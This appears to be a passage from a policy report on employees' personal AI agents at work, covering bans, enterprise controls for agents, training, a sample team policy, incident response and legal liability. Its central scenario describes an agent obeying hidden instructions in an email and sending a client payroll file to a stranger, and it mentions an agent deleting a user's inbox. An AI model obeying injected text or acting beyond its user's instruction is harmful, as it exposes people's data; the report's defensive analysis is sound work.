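A ban reduces risk only if it deters enough people to make up for the agents that others hide because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people at a company would each connect a personal agent if it were allowed. The company would find 45 of these agents and cut the risk from each by 80%, for instance by narrowing its access. If an unrestricted agent counts as one unit of risk, the 15 hidden agents add 15 units and the other 45 add 9, for a total of 24.

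Now suppose the company bans personal agents, and everyone who ignores the ban successfully hides their agent. The ban is better only if fewer than 24 people ignore it, so it must deter more than 60% of the would-be users. If the company would find only 15 of the 60 agents without a ban, the total without a ban is 48 units, and the ban needs to deter only a little over 20%.

In some jobs, narrowing an agent's access wouldn't help because the harm is done as soon as an outside service receives the data. In the 2026 case *United States v. Heppner*, a court ruled that legal privilege did not protect case-strategy material that a defendant had entered into a consumer AI assistant. Limiting what the assistant could do next would not have restored the privilege. For data like this, a ban helps if it reduces the number of users at all, even if it makes the remaining users harder to find.

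In May 2026 CB Financial Services, the parent of a community bank, notified the US securities regulator that an employee had uploaded customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. Afterwards the company blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data. The employee had used a personal account and device, so blocking sites on the office network would probably not have stopped the upload, and the tighter access may matter more.

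A ban also creates a clear duty. An employee who reads "no personal agents on work accounts" doesn't have to judge whether a mailbox scope is too broad, and an administrator who finds a Muse grant can revoke it without a discussion. Many organisations lack such clear rules. Canale and Soulis report that only 37% of the breached organisations in IBM's 2025 study had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI.

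Another advantage of a ban is speed. Massive could send its warning the day its chief executive grew worried, whereas a proper review of OpenClaw would have taken weeks. But a hurried ban should have an end date, because the product and the reasons for banning it may change.

### Permission on conditions

Allowing personal agents makes sense where the data aren't very sensitive and the company has no agent to offer. The main advantage is that employees have a reason to tell the employer about their agents. The employer can then give each agent a separate account, revoke its access when a security flaw emerges and remind the employee to clear its memory before leaving the company.

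The employer can verify from its own records that an agent uses the separate account, has read-only access and loses that access after 90 days. But it can't verify that the employee has told Muse to ask before sending email, or has switched off training on their chats. Conditions it can't verify are still worth setting, since most staff act in good faith, but the risk should be acceptable even if an employee forgets them.

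Permitting agents also lets an employer decide about each one separately. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 unofficial IT systems that traced what happened after companies found them. Some companies phased out or replaced the system, while others kept it, managed by either the IT department or the business unit that used it. An employer could likewise move a salesperson's useful deal tracker into a company system and end a forgotten agent's access.

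Most of the effort goes into reviewing, because each approval covers one product as it was when reviewed, and these products change quickly. An employer that approved Muse as a cloud agent in early September 2026 would have had to review it again within weeks, when Meta released the Mac app that can read local files.

### Grok Bot and dots for companies

With a company-provided agent, a business subscription doesn't guarantee useful controls, and some of them are off until an administrator turns them on.

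SpaceXAI opened its agent to large companies on September 3, 2026, about three weeks after the consumer launch. The announcement, xAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), promised controls over access, networks and auditing. The company also offered existing enterprise customers two free weeks, during which they could invite their entire organisation, including people without a paid seat. Such an offer can spread an approved tool quickly and leave employers little time to write rules for it.

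According to xAI's *Teams and enterprises*, Enterprise administrators can switch Grok Bot on or off for the whole organisation, limit the bots' network connections and restrict which MCP servers they use. They can also require automatic review of the bots' actions under the company's own rules. Smaller customers who sign up for a Teams plan without going through sales don't get these settings. These employers hold the contract but have little more insight into what a bot does than they would with an employee's personal agent.

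Even on the Enterprise plan, the audit log covers events such as creating a bot, changing its access or setting up a routine, but not everything a bot does. Recording a bot's actions is a separate setting that xAI leaves off by default. If an administrator turns it on, the employer has to send the records to its own collection system, because they don't appear on the audit log page.

Unless a company sets a network policy, its bots may also connect anywhere. Cursor warns that every bot an employee runs can use any connector the company permits. If an employer approved a connector to the customer database for an employee's sales bot, that employee's recruiting bot could use it too.

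If a company enables Grok Bot with its default settings and a bot emails the wrong price list to a customer, the log may show who created the bot and when, but not the steps that led to the email. An administrator has to turn on action recording beforehand to capture those steps.

Approved agents can also spread errors when employees copy them. SpaceXAI suggests that employees share a successful bot with colleagues as a template. If a finance employee's bot wrongly treats disputed invoices as overdue and ten colleagues copy it, their bots will send the same wrong reminders. Someone should review a template before it is shared.

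OpenAI gave its large customers two weeks to decide whether to allow dots, then turned them on for every company that hadn't opted out. From November 4 to November 18, 2026, members of an Enterprise workspace could use dots only if an administrator enabled them, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI confirmed the new default in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* on December 2.

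According to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026), each employee still has to create their own dot after the change. Employees who do can immediately connect apps and start background research. If an administrator missed the deadline, staff may therefore be using a company-provided agent that nobody at the company decided to offer.

Opting out for selected groups takes care, because an employee can use dots if any of their ChatGPT roles allows them, even if another role turns them off. A company might disable dots for the finance role and overlook an accountant who is also in a project group that allows them. Digital Matters reports that OpenAI advises checking people's effective permissions before and after the switch.

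The default is defensible because an employee who already has a managed dot has less reason to sign up for a private one, and the managed version comes with controls such as role-based access to apps. An employer that has no rules yet would still do better to opt out for a few weeks while it writes them, then enable dots for one team.

### Whether an approved agent replaces personal ones

Giving staff an AI tool may not stop them from using their own, though employers often provide one for that reason. Canale and Soulis report that, in a global survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These figures add up to 112%, so for at least 12% of these employees, the employer's tool had not fully replaced public ones.

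The survey can't show what would have happened without the employer's tools, and many respondents who used only public tools may not have had an alternative. In January 2026 Netskope, which sells security software for cloud services, reported from monitoring data that the share of generative AI users at its customers who used personal accounts had fallen from 78% to 47% in a year. The share using company-managed accounts had risen from 25% to 62%.

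Netskope's figures imply that the number of people using personal accounts grew by about 80% in a year, even though their share of all users fell from 78% to 47%. The average number of users roughly tripled, so for every 78 people using personal accounts at the start, there were about 141 a year later. An employer would expect the share to fall if approved tools were replacing personal ones, but it could also have fallen because new users went straight to the company's tool while most existing users kept their own.

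Some companies may also have blocked personal accounts when they introduced their own tool, so providing the tool may not explain the whole fall in the share. The data are also mainly about chatbots, and switching agents is harder because the employee would lose the memory, connections and routines they have built up.

An employer can get better evidence from its own staff by introducing its agent in stages. It could give the agent to ten randomly chosen teams in January and ten others in April, then compare the number of new personal-agent grants in the two groups over those three months. The comparison is fair because both groups have the same rules and hear the same news.

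When a company with a verified internet domain adds employees to its ChatGPT workspace, OpenAI requires some of them to migrate or deactivate their personal workspace. A change described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) gives them seven days to do so. They can't enter the company's workspace until they do.

This gives an employer a rare chance to bring existing personal use under its control, but it has two gaps. Employees can export their conversations first, so company data may still leave. The rule also depends on the company's domain, so it presumably doesn't cover accounts opened with a private email address.

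Staff will keep using the company's agent only if it does the job. Bello and Hastings argue that people turn to personal tools when approved ones are slow, unavailable or unsuited to the task. For example, a finance team whose approved agent can't open the accounting system may use Muse, which is free, to chase invoices.

### What training can change

Training works best when people make mistakes because they lack knowledge. But Bello and Hastings cite survey evidence that a majority use unapproved AI tools despite knowing the policy. A course that explains the policy again would give these employees no new reason to follow it.

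Expertise doesn't prevent every accident, either. Summer Yue, whose OpenClaw agents deleted her inbox, was director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory (Krebs on Security, 2026). A better-informed user might have tried the agent on a test inbox for longer, but no course could have taught her to notice when the software dropped her instruction.

Prompt injection leaves even less for training to improve, since nobody can learn to spot hidden text that only the agent reads.

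The closest large body of evidence on training concerns phishing, in which an attacker tries to trick a person into clicking a link or revealing a password. In a randomised trial reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who fell for a message saw training material unless they were in the control group.

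Trained employees failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. At that rate, an organisation would have to train about 59 people to prevent one failure per campaign. There was also no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed the annual security course and how likely they were to fail.

One reason may be that most people spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later, but they chose to finish it and may already have been more careful.

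An earlier experiment was more discouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who got training after falling for a simulated phishing message did not become more resistant, and some became more susceptible. The researchers suggested the training might have given people a false sense of security.

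These results apply only partly to personal agents. Someone who clicks a phishing link has been deceived and usually decides within seconds. Connecting an agent is deliberate and takes several minutes, so an employee has more time to remember a rule, which should make training more effective. But the employee also gains something by breaking the rule, unlike a phishing victim, which should make training less effective.

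Relying on an annual course to keep agents away from company data would therefore be unwise. Training is more likely to work for choices that employees are willing to make but don't know about. In half an hour, a team could learn to recognise a scope that covers the whole mailbox, give an agent one file instead of a folder, and revoke an agent's access rather than just delete the app. An employer can check whether the training worked by using its own records to compare the scopes that staff grant before and after the session.

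### Warnings and notices at the moment of use

In the same experiment, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun found that warnings on suspicious emails were effective. People see a warning when they are about to act, so they don't have to remember earlier training.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) provides evidence on a much larger scale, from more than 25 million browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, compared with a third of Firefox's. The gap between two browsers with similar warnings suggests that a warning's design strongly affects whether people heed it.

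A good place to warn staff about personal agents is the message they see when an unapproved app is blocked. Besides telling them where to ask for approval, the company could use the message to explain that the agent could have read their entire mailbox, and to link to the company's own agent.

Canale and Soulis built a notice into Agent Detector for users who already have an agent on their laptop. It explains the company's policy and approved tools, requests an acknowledgement and records which version of the notice the user accepted. They prefer this to blocking, partly because they expect a block to push people towards personal devices, and partly because well-meaning staff may only need to learn that a policy exists and whom to ask.

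The notice was tested on one workstation, not on employees, so the test doesn't show whether it changes what people do. The acknowledgement shows only that someone clicked a button, not that they read the text, and it doesn't give them permission to keep the agent.

The notice could appear too often to be effective. In the version Canale and Soulis tested, it returns at every hourly scan while the tool remains on the laptop, even if the company has approved the tool. Someone who keeps an approved agent would see it about eight times in a working day, or 40 times a week. People who dismiss that many irrelevant notices are unlikely to read a relevant one carefully. Canale and Soulis recognise this and suggest scanning without showing the notice at first, while the company completes its list of approved tools. The company could then show the notice only for unapproved agents, and again when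 its policy changes.

Colleagues and managers also influence what people do. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 survey, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. A manager who openly uses the company's agent and mentions its mistakes may reduce that reluctance more than a notice would. Bello and Hastings recommend setting this kind of example and reporting near misses, but their model does not estimate the example's effect.

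### A policy for one finance team

A workable policy can fit on one page if it covers one team's actual work. Suppose a team of eight chases late payments, and the company provides a managed agent with action recording switched on. The policy could read as follows:

1. **Data.** Use the company's agent for anything that contains customer data. It may read the list of late payers, customers' replies about invoices and our reminder templates. It may not read payroll files, legal advice or messages about a disputed debt. You may use your own agent for public information, such as a customer's published address, but do not connect it to a work account or give it company files.
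2. **Actions.** The agent may search these sources, draft reminders and update the "last contacted" column. You read each reminder and send it yourself. No agent may make a payment or change bank details.
3. **Approval.** Ask the finance manager before an agent sends email without your review, reads a new kind of data or connects to another system. Ask IT if you need to use a personal agent with company data. You will get an answer within two working days. If the answer is yes, IT will set up a separate account for the agent, with an end date.
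4. **Mistakes.** If an agent sends, changes, deletes or shares something it shouldn't, pause it and call the security desk immediately. Do the same if you have connected a personal agent to a work account. Don't delete the agent or its history. You will not be disciplined for an honest mistake that you report by the end of the next working day.

The company can enforce much of this itself. It can limit its agent to the listed sources, deny it permission to send email and require approval before any outside app reads the mailbox. Other parts depend on the staff, because the company's systems would not stop someone from photographing the list of late payers and giving the picture to Muse.

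After a month, if the drafts have needed few corrections, the manager might let the agent send first reminders for small debts without review. If the team had corrected 6 of 600 drafts, a 1% error rate, an agent that sends 150 reminders a week would make one or two uncorrected mistakes a week. The manager can judge whether that is acceptable for a polite reminder about £80, but it would not be acceptable for a letter that threatens legal action.

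The promise not to punish honest reports is meant to bring problems to light while they can still be contained. Suppose an employee notices that a personal agent, connected against the rules, has emailed one customer's account statement to another. If the employee reports it at once, an administrator can revoke the agent's access within minutes and ask the recipient to delete the message. An employee who expects dismissal may delete the app instead, which could leave the OAuth grant active for months.

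Phishing research gives some support for relying on staff reports. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails and found that their reports quickly revealed new campaigns. Employees kept reporting throughout the long experiment, and handling the reports remained manageable. But reporting a stranger's email is easier than reporting one's own mistake, so employees need to believe the promise that they won't be punished for reporting. The policy should state that this promise doesn't cover people who copy data deliberately or hide a known leak.

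Eight people who use agents every week will probably have a few near misses in the first three months. If the security desk has received no reports by then, the manager can encourage reporting by describing a near miss of their own at the next team meeting.

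## Establishing what an agent did and who is responsible

Suppose that at 2:14 a.m., while an adviser at an accounting firm is asleep, an email goes from the adviser's account to a stranger. The email includes a client's payroll file, with the names, salaries and bank details of 240 people. The firm's mail log shows the adviser as the sender.

Weeks earlier, the adviser had connected a vendor-hosted agent to the work mailbox to sort new mail overnight. One of Monday's messages contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them. The record of what the agent read and did is in the adviser's private vendor account, which the firm can't open.

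### Four explanations for one log entry

An investigator can't tell from the sender's name alone whether the adviser, the agent or a thief sent the file. Each would typically leave different traces.

| What happened | The firm's records | The agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser sent the file | The adviser's usual device and network address | Nothing at 2:14 |
| The agent misunderstood its task | The agent's app ID and its vendor's network address | The adviser's instruction, then a request to send the file |
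| The agent obeyed hidden instructions | The same app ID and address, and a hostile email that arrived earlier | The text of the hostile email, then a request to send the file |
| A thief used the agent's token | The same app ID, but usually an unfamiliar address | Nothing at 2:14 |

The firm's own records may be enough to rule out the adviser or a thief. They are less useful for telling a mistake from an attack, because a hostile email in the mailbox doesn't prove that the agent acted on it. If the agent had worked in the adviser's own browser, the firm might not be able to tell the agent's actions from the adviser's.

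A timestamped list of the agent's tool requests is much better evidence of why it sent the file than the agent's own explanation. The model will produce a plausible explanation from whatever text it has at that moment, which may no longer include the hostile email. However, the adviser can delete the list, and an attacker may have changed it. In NebuSec's demonstration against Muse, a web page could alter the user's stored conversations.

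### When the company owns the agent

In March 2026, an employee at Meta followed an in-house agent's advice and exposed sensitive data to colleagues. The employee carried out the last step, so a log of that step would presumably show the employee's name, as in the adviser's case. But Meta ran the agent, which had posted its advice on the company's own forum, so investigators could compare the post, the agent's record and the employee's action without asking anyone for access. If a personal agent had given the same advice in a private chat, Meta might have found only that an employee had made a bad change.

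Meta was the employer and owned both the agent and the exposed systems, so it had no outside vendor to pursue. It still had to decide how much responsibility lay with the people who let the agent post and how much with the employee who relied on its advice. Requiring approval before an agent changes anything would not have solved this, since the agent only gave advice.

### The first day

The firm should respond in roughly this order:

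1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the mail, sign-in and app-permission logs, save the hostile email with its technical headers, and record the scopes and date of the grant. Ask the adviser to pause the agent and delete nothing.
2. Revoke the grant and block the app, then delete any API keys the agent used and end open sessions.
3. Ask the adviser for the agent's record of that night, and ask the vendor to keep its own.
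4. Work out which data reached the stranger, which reached only the vendor, and which the agent never opened.
5. Notify the client, regulators and affected people where the law or a contract requires it.

Revoking the grant early rarely destroys the main evidence. The mail service stops accepting the token, but its logs of earlier requests normally remain until they expire. The grant may disappear from the list of connected apps, so an administrator should copy that entry first, which takes a minute or two.

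Disconnecting the mailbox in the agent's own app is riskier, because a vendor may then delete the data it fetched. The administrator should cut off access on the firm's side, and the adviser should export the agent's history before changing anything in the app.

If the agent is still sending out files, the firm should revoke its access at once, before copying logs. An agent that forwards one client file a minute would send another 20 if copying the logs took 20 minutes.

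The best record of what a local agent did is often on the laptop it ran on. Wiping the laptop, a common response to malware, would destroy that record. Disconnecting it from the network stops any data leak and keeps the files.

### What an employer may demand from a private account

An employer can generally require staff to answer questions about their work and return company data. But logging in to an employee's private account may be illegal, even if the password is saved on a company laptop. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a fitness business had used saved login details to read a former employee's private email. A federal court in New York held that this violated the Stored Communications Act, the US law that protects messages held by online services. The case concerned email, but an employer would be unwise to assume that an agent's chat history has less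 protection.

Some American states also restrict what an employer can ask for. California's Labor Code generally bars employers from demanding access to personal "social media", which it defines broadly enough to include online accounts. But an employer may request content that it reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation. The firm could probably ask for the agent's record of Monday night, but it should not ask for the password.

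In Europe, the leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company read an employee's messages on a chat account he had opened for work at its request, then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had not properly protected his private life. They should have considered whether he had prior notice, how far the monitoring went, what reason the company had for it and whether a less intrusive method was available. An agent account that an employee opened privately would presumably deserve at least as much protection.

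The firm could therefore ask the adviser to export only the entries between Monday evening and Tuesday morning that involve the work mailbox. The same agent may have handled a medical appointment that night, so an outside lawyer could remove private material before the firm reads the export.

The vendor is unlikely to help without the adviser's cooperation. It has no contract with the firm, and the Stored Communications Act, if it applies, generally bars the vendor from disclosing the contents of a user's messages without the user's consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the adviser can request a copy of their own personal data. The vendor has one month to respond and can extend that by two months. If the dispute reaches court, a judge may order the adviser to hand over relevant records.

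### Working out what to report, and by when

The firm has lost at least the payroll file and at most everything the grant allowed the agent to read. Mail logs can narrow this range if they record which messages an app opened, as Microsoft's can. Suppose they show that the agent opened 1,900 of the mailbox's 30,000 messages, 60 of them after the hostile email arrived. The attacker could have received any of those 60, but the other 1,840 probably went only to the vendor.

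Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, as it probably is when a criminal knows their salaries and bank details. According to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If an administrator confirms the leak at 10:00 on Tuesday, the deadline is 10:00 on Friday, long before the vendor has to answer the adviser. The firm can send what it knows by then and add details later.

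If the firm only processes the payroll on the client's instructions, it must tell the client without undue delay, and the client notifies the regulator. The contract between them may set its own deadline.

An employer may have to report a breach even if no attacker was involved. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that entering personal data into AI chatbots can cause a breach, and said it had received several reports of staff doing this. In one case, an employee of a medical practice had entered patients' data against the practice's rules. By the same reasoning, if an administrator finds that a private agent has been reading customers' emails, the employer may have 72 hours from then to assess and report it.

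The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. The proposal was still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Blame, discipline and liability

The firm might owe the client compensation for the leak even if it has no good reason to punish the adviser. Moral blame depends on what each party intended, knew and could easily have prevented. The attacker meant to steal the file. The vendor sold an agent knowing that hidden text can sometimes control it. The adviser gave that agent access to other people's salaries, and the firm may have left its consent settings open for years.

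Discipline depends mainly on whether the adviser knew of a rule and broke it, and whether the firm had enforced it against others. British tribunals use a test from *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), which requires the employer to genuinely believe in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds, after a reasonable investigation. A log entry with the adviser's name at 2:14 would hardly satisfy that test by itself.

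The firm may be legally liable to the client even if no one was at fault. If it promised to keep the file confidential, it may have broken that promise no matter who sent the email.

The client could also argue that the firm is liable for the adviser's negligence. In the United States and England, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their employment. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer, but sorting the firm's mail plainly serves the employer.

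A ban doesn't necessarily protect the employer from liability. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus although his employer's printed instructions forbade it. The company was still liable because he was doing his job, even though he did it badly. But in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), where an auditor published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. The adviser's case is closer to the bus driver's, though the client would first have to show that connecting the agent was negligent.

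The GDPR makes it even harder for an employer to blame its staff. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller can't avoid paying compensation merely by pointing to a mistake by someone acting under its authority. An employee who takes data for their own purposes may become a controller themselves, but an adviser sorting client mail isn't taking data for their own purposes.

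The attacker is the most obvious defendant but usually the hardest to find. The vendor is also hard to sue, because its contract is with the adviser and probably limits what it has to pay. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but only individuals can claim under them, and they can't claim for data they use professionally.

No court appears to have ruled on an employer's liability for an employee's personal agent. These cases about drivers, auditors and data controllers are the closest guidance available.

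### When an agent makes a promise

An agent can also bind people to a contract. Suppose the adviser's agent had answered a client's email by offering next year's accounts at half price, and the client had accepted. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act adds the condition that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

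When an adviser's personal agent offers a client a discount, the hard question is whether the adviser or the firm is responsible. The client received the offer from the firm's email address, in the name of someone who normally quotes prices. Under ordinary agency law, the firm may be bound by a discount it never authorised if the client could reasonably believe the adviser had authority to offer it. The firm would have a better defence if the price was so low that the client must have recognised a mistake.

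Courts and tribunals have ruled on automated systems that companies ran themselves. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate, after examining what the programmer knew when writing the code. Examining the programmer's knowledge suits a program with fixed rules, but it may not help a court much when an AI model makes an offer its user never anticipated.

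### Whether the user's permission is enough

The adviser allowed the agent to use the mailbox, but the firm would have objected. The closest American case on such a conflict is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it had not authorised Perplexity's AI products to use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

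On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order. The CFAA applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges considered who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and receives navigation instructions back, while only the user's browser contacts Amazon. On this basis, the court concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the store.

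FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full court on August 18 to rehear the case. The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court decided who was accessing the computers, not that a user's permission overrides the owner's objection. It noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's warning: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." In comments published with that article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead.

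Amazon has since turned to contract law. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, with a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint the next day, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depended on evidence that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so contrary evidence could change the outcome.

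An employer can give its staff instructions as well as publish terms, so in that respect it is in a stronger position than Amazon. The employer would probably still struggle to use the CFAA against an adviser who let an agent open files he or she was allowed to open. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using permitted access for an improper purpose doesn't violate the CFAA. The adviser could still have broken the employment contract.

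It is less clear whether the employer could use the CFAA against the agent's vendor. Comet runs on the user's computer, but a vendor-hosted agent such as Muse contacts the mail service from the vendor's servers. Ropes & Gray expect that the vendor-hosted design may lead to a different result. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, written before the August ruling, cites Ryanair's suit against the travel company Booking, in which the court held that a company that directs someone else's unauthorised access may itself be liable. A vendor might answer that the employee directed the agent.

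An employer that objects to personal agents should say so in writing and block them where it can. That would make it harder to argue that the permission an employee gave an agent also counted as the employer's.

### Who deploys a private agent under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers". The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The exception depends on the activity, not on who pays for the subscription, so it shouldn't apply to an adviser who sorts client mail with a private agent.

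It is less clear whether the deployer is the adviser or the firm. If the firm encouraged staff to use their own agents, it could hardly deny that they used them under its authority. If it banned them and enforced the ban, the deployer is more plausibly the adviser. No court appears to have decided this either.

The answer has limited consequences for ordinary office work, but an agent that ranks job applicants could fall under the Act's high-risk rules. The 2026 amendment postponed these rules, but once they apply, deployers of high-risk systems will have to provide human oversight and keep any system logs they control. An employer doesn't control the logs in an employee's private account, which is a good reason to keep personal agents out of recruitment.

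The amendment also softened the duty to teach staff about AI. Previously, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the old duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

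A company that provides an approved chatbot is already its deployer, so it has this duty regardless of who deploys the adviser's agent. A short session on scopes and revoking access would sensibly help to meet it.

### Protecting secrets without watching everything

The payroll file may not be a trade secret, but the firm's pricing model could be. In both the EU and the United States, the law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Suppose a former employee joins a competitor with the pricing model still in their agent's memory. The competitor's lawyers might point out that the firm knew staff were connecting private agents to its files and did nothing. The firm would probably not lose its protection over one agent it hadn't noticed, but it might if it had openly tolerated such agents for years.

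An employer can take reasonable steps without reading everything. In Germany, a works council, which represents staff, has a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour. New York requires employers that monitor email or internet use to notify staff in writing. Under the GDPR, an employer must limit monitoring to what its purpose requires. The employer could check which apps have access to the mailbox before it considers reading anyone's messages. Canale and Soulis took a similar approach when designing their detector.

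### The payroll file under three policies

The firm's position after the payroll leak would depend partly on whether it had banned personal agents with a clear rule that it enforced, tolerated them because managers knew and said nothing, or encouraged them by praising staff who automated their work. No ruling settles these issues, so the table shows how each would probably go.

| Issue | Banned | Tolerated | Encouraged |
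|---|---|---|---|
| The client's contract claim | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Liability for the adviser's negligence | Possible, since the adviser was doing the firm's work | More likely | Most likely |
| The firm's own fault | Lower, if it also limited access | Higher, because it knew of the risk | Highest, unless it also provided safeguards |
| Discipline of the adviser | Possible, with allowance for prompt reporting | Hard to justify | Very hard to justify for following the firm's advice |
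| Deployer under the AI Act | Probably the adviser | Unclear | Probably the firm |

A ban on personal agents helps the firm more against the adviser than against the client, who lost the same file and can rely on the same promise of confidentiality whether or not the firm had a ban. Under the GDPR, regulators can also consider what the firm did to prevent the breach when they decide on a fine. A written ban would count for little if any employee could still connect an agent to the mailbox with two clicks.

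Tolerating the agents may be the worst position for the firm, because it has neither the benefit of a ban nor the safeguards that might come with official permission. Emails between managers could prove that the firm knew about them. If it then dismissed the adviser, a tribunal might ask why nobody had objected to the other agents in the office.

If the firm encouraged use of the agent, most of the responsibility inside the firm moves from the adviser to management. The adviser can still bear some of it, for example if the firm had told staff to give agents a separate account with no payroll files and the adviser had connected the ordinary mailbox to save time. The adviser would then have ignored the one measure that could have kept the file safe.

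The attacker's guilt and the vendor's share of the responsibility are the same under all three policies. The vendor's share depends on how well it protected the agent and what it told the user about the risk.

### Who keeps the memory and routines

In practice, the adviser keeps the agent, its memory and its routines after leaving the firm, but may not have the legal rights to all of the contents. In the United States and the UK, an employer normally owns the copyright in text that staff write as part of their job. That could include a long set of instructions for preparing a client's tax return, but a one-line routine may be too short for copyright. In the United States, notes that the agent wrote without a human author probably have no copyright owner.

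The firm's better claim is usually confidentiality. A note that a client plans to sell a subsidiary remains confidential wherever the agent stored it. But the EU's trade-secrets directive doesn't let employers restrict the experience and skills that people honestly acquire at work, so the adviser can keep using a good method for sorting mail. An agent may have saved the method and the client's plans in the same note, in which case someone has to separate them.

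This is easier to do before the adviser leaves. The adviser could export the useful routines, and a colleague could try them in the company's agent. They may need changes because that agent has different connections and memory. The adviser could then delete the client notes and confirm the deletion in writing. If the payroll leak is still under investigation, an outside lawyer should first receive a copy of the relevant records, because deleting them could destroy evidence. Employment contracts could set out these steps, as Dans expected.

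The firm also needs to know what the agent was doing. If it flagged tax deadlines every night, the warnings stop when an administrator closes the adviser's account. The rest of the firm may not learn that the warnings existed until a client misses a deadline.
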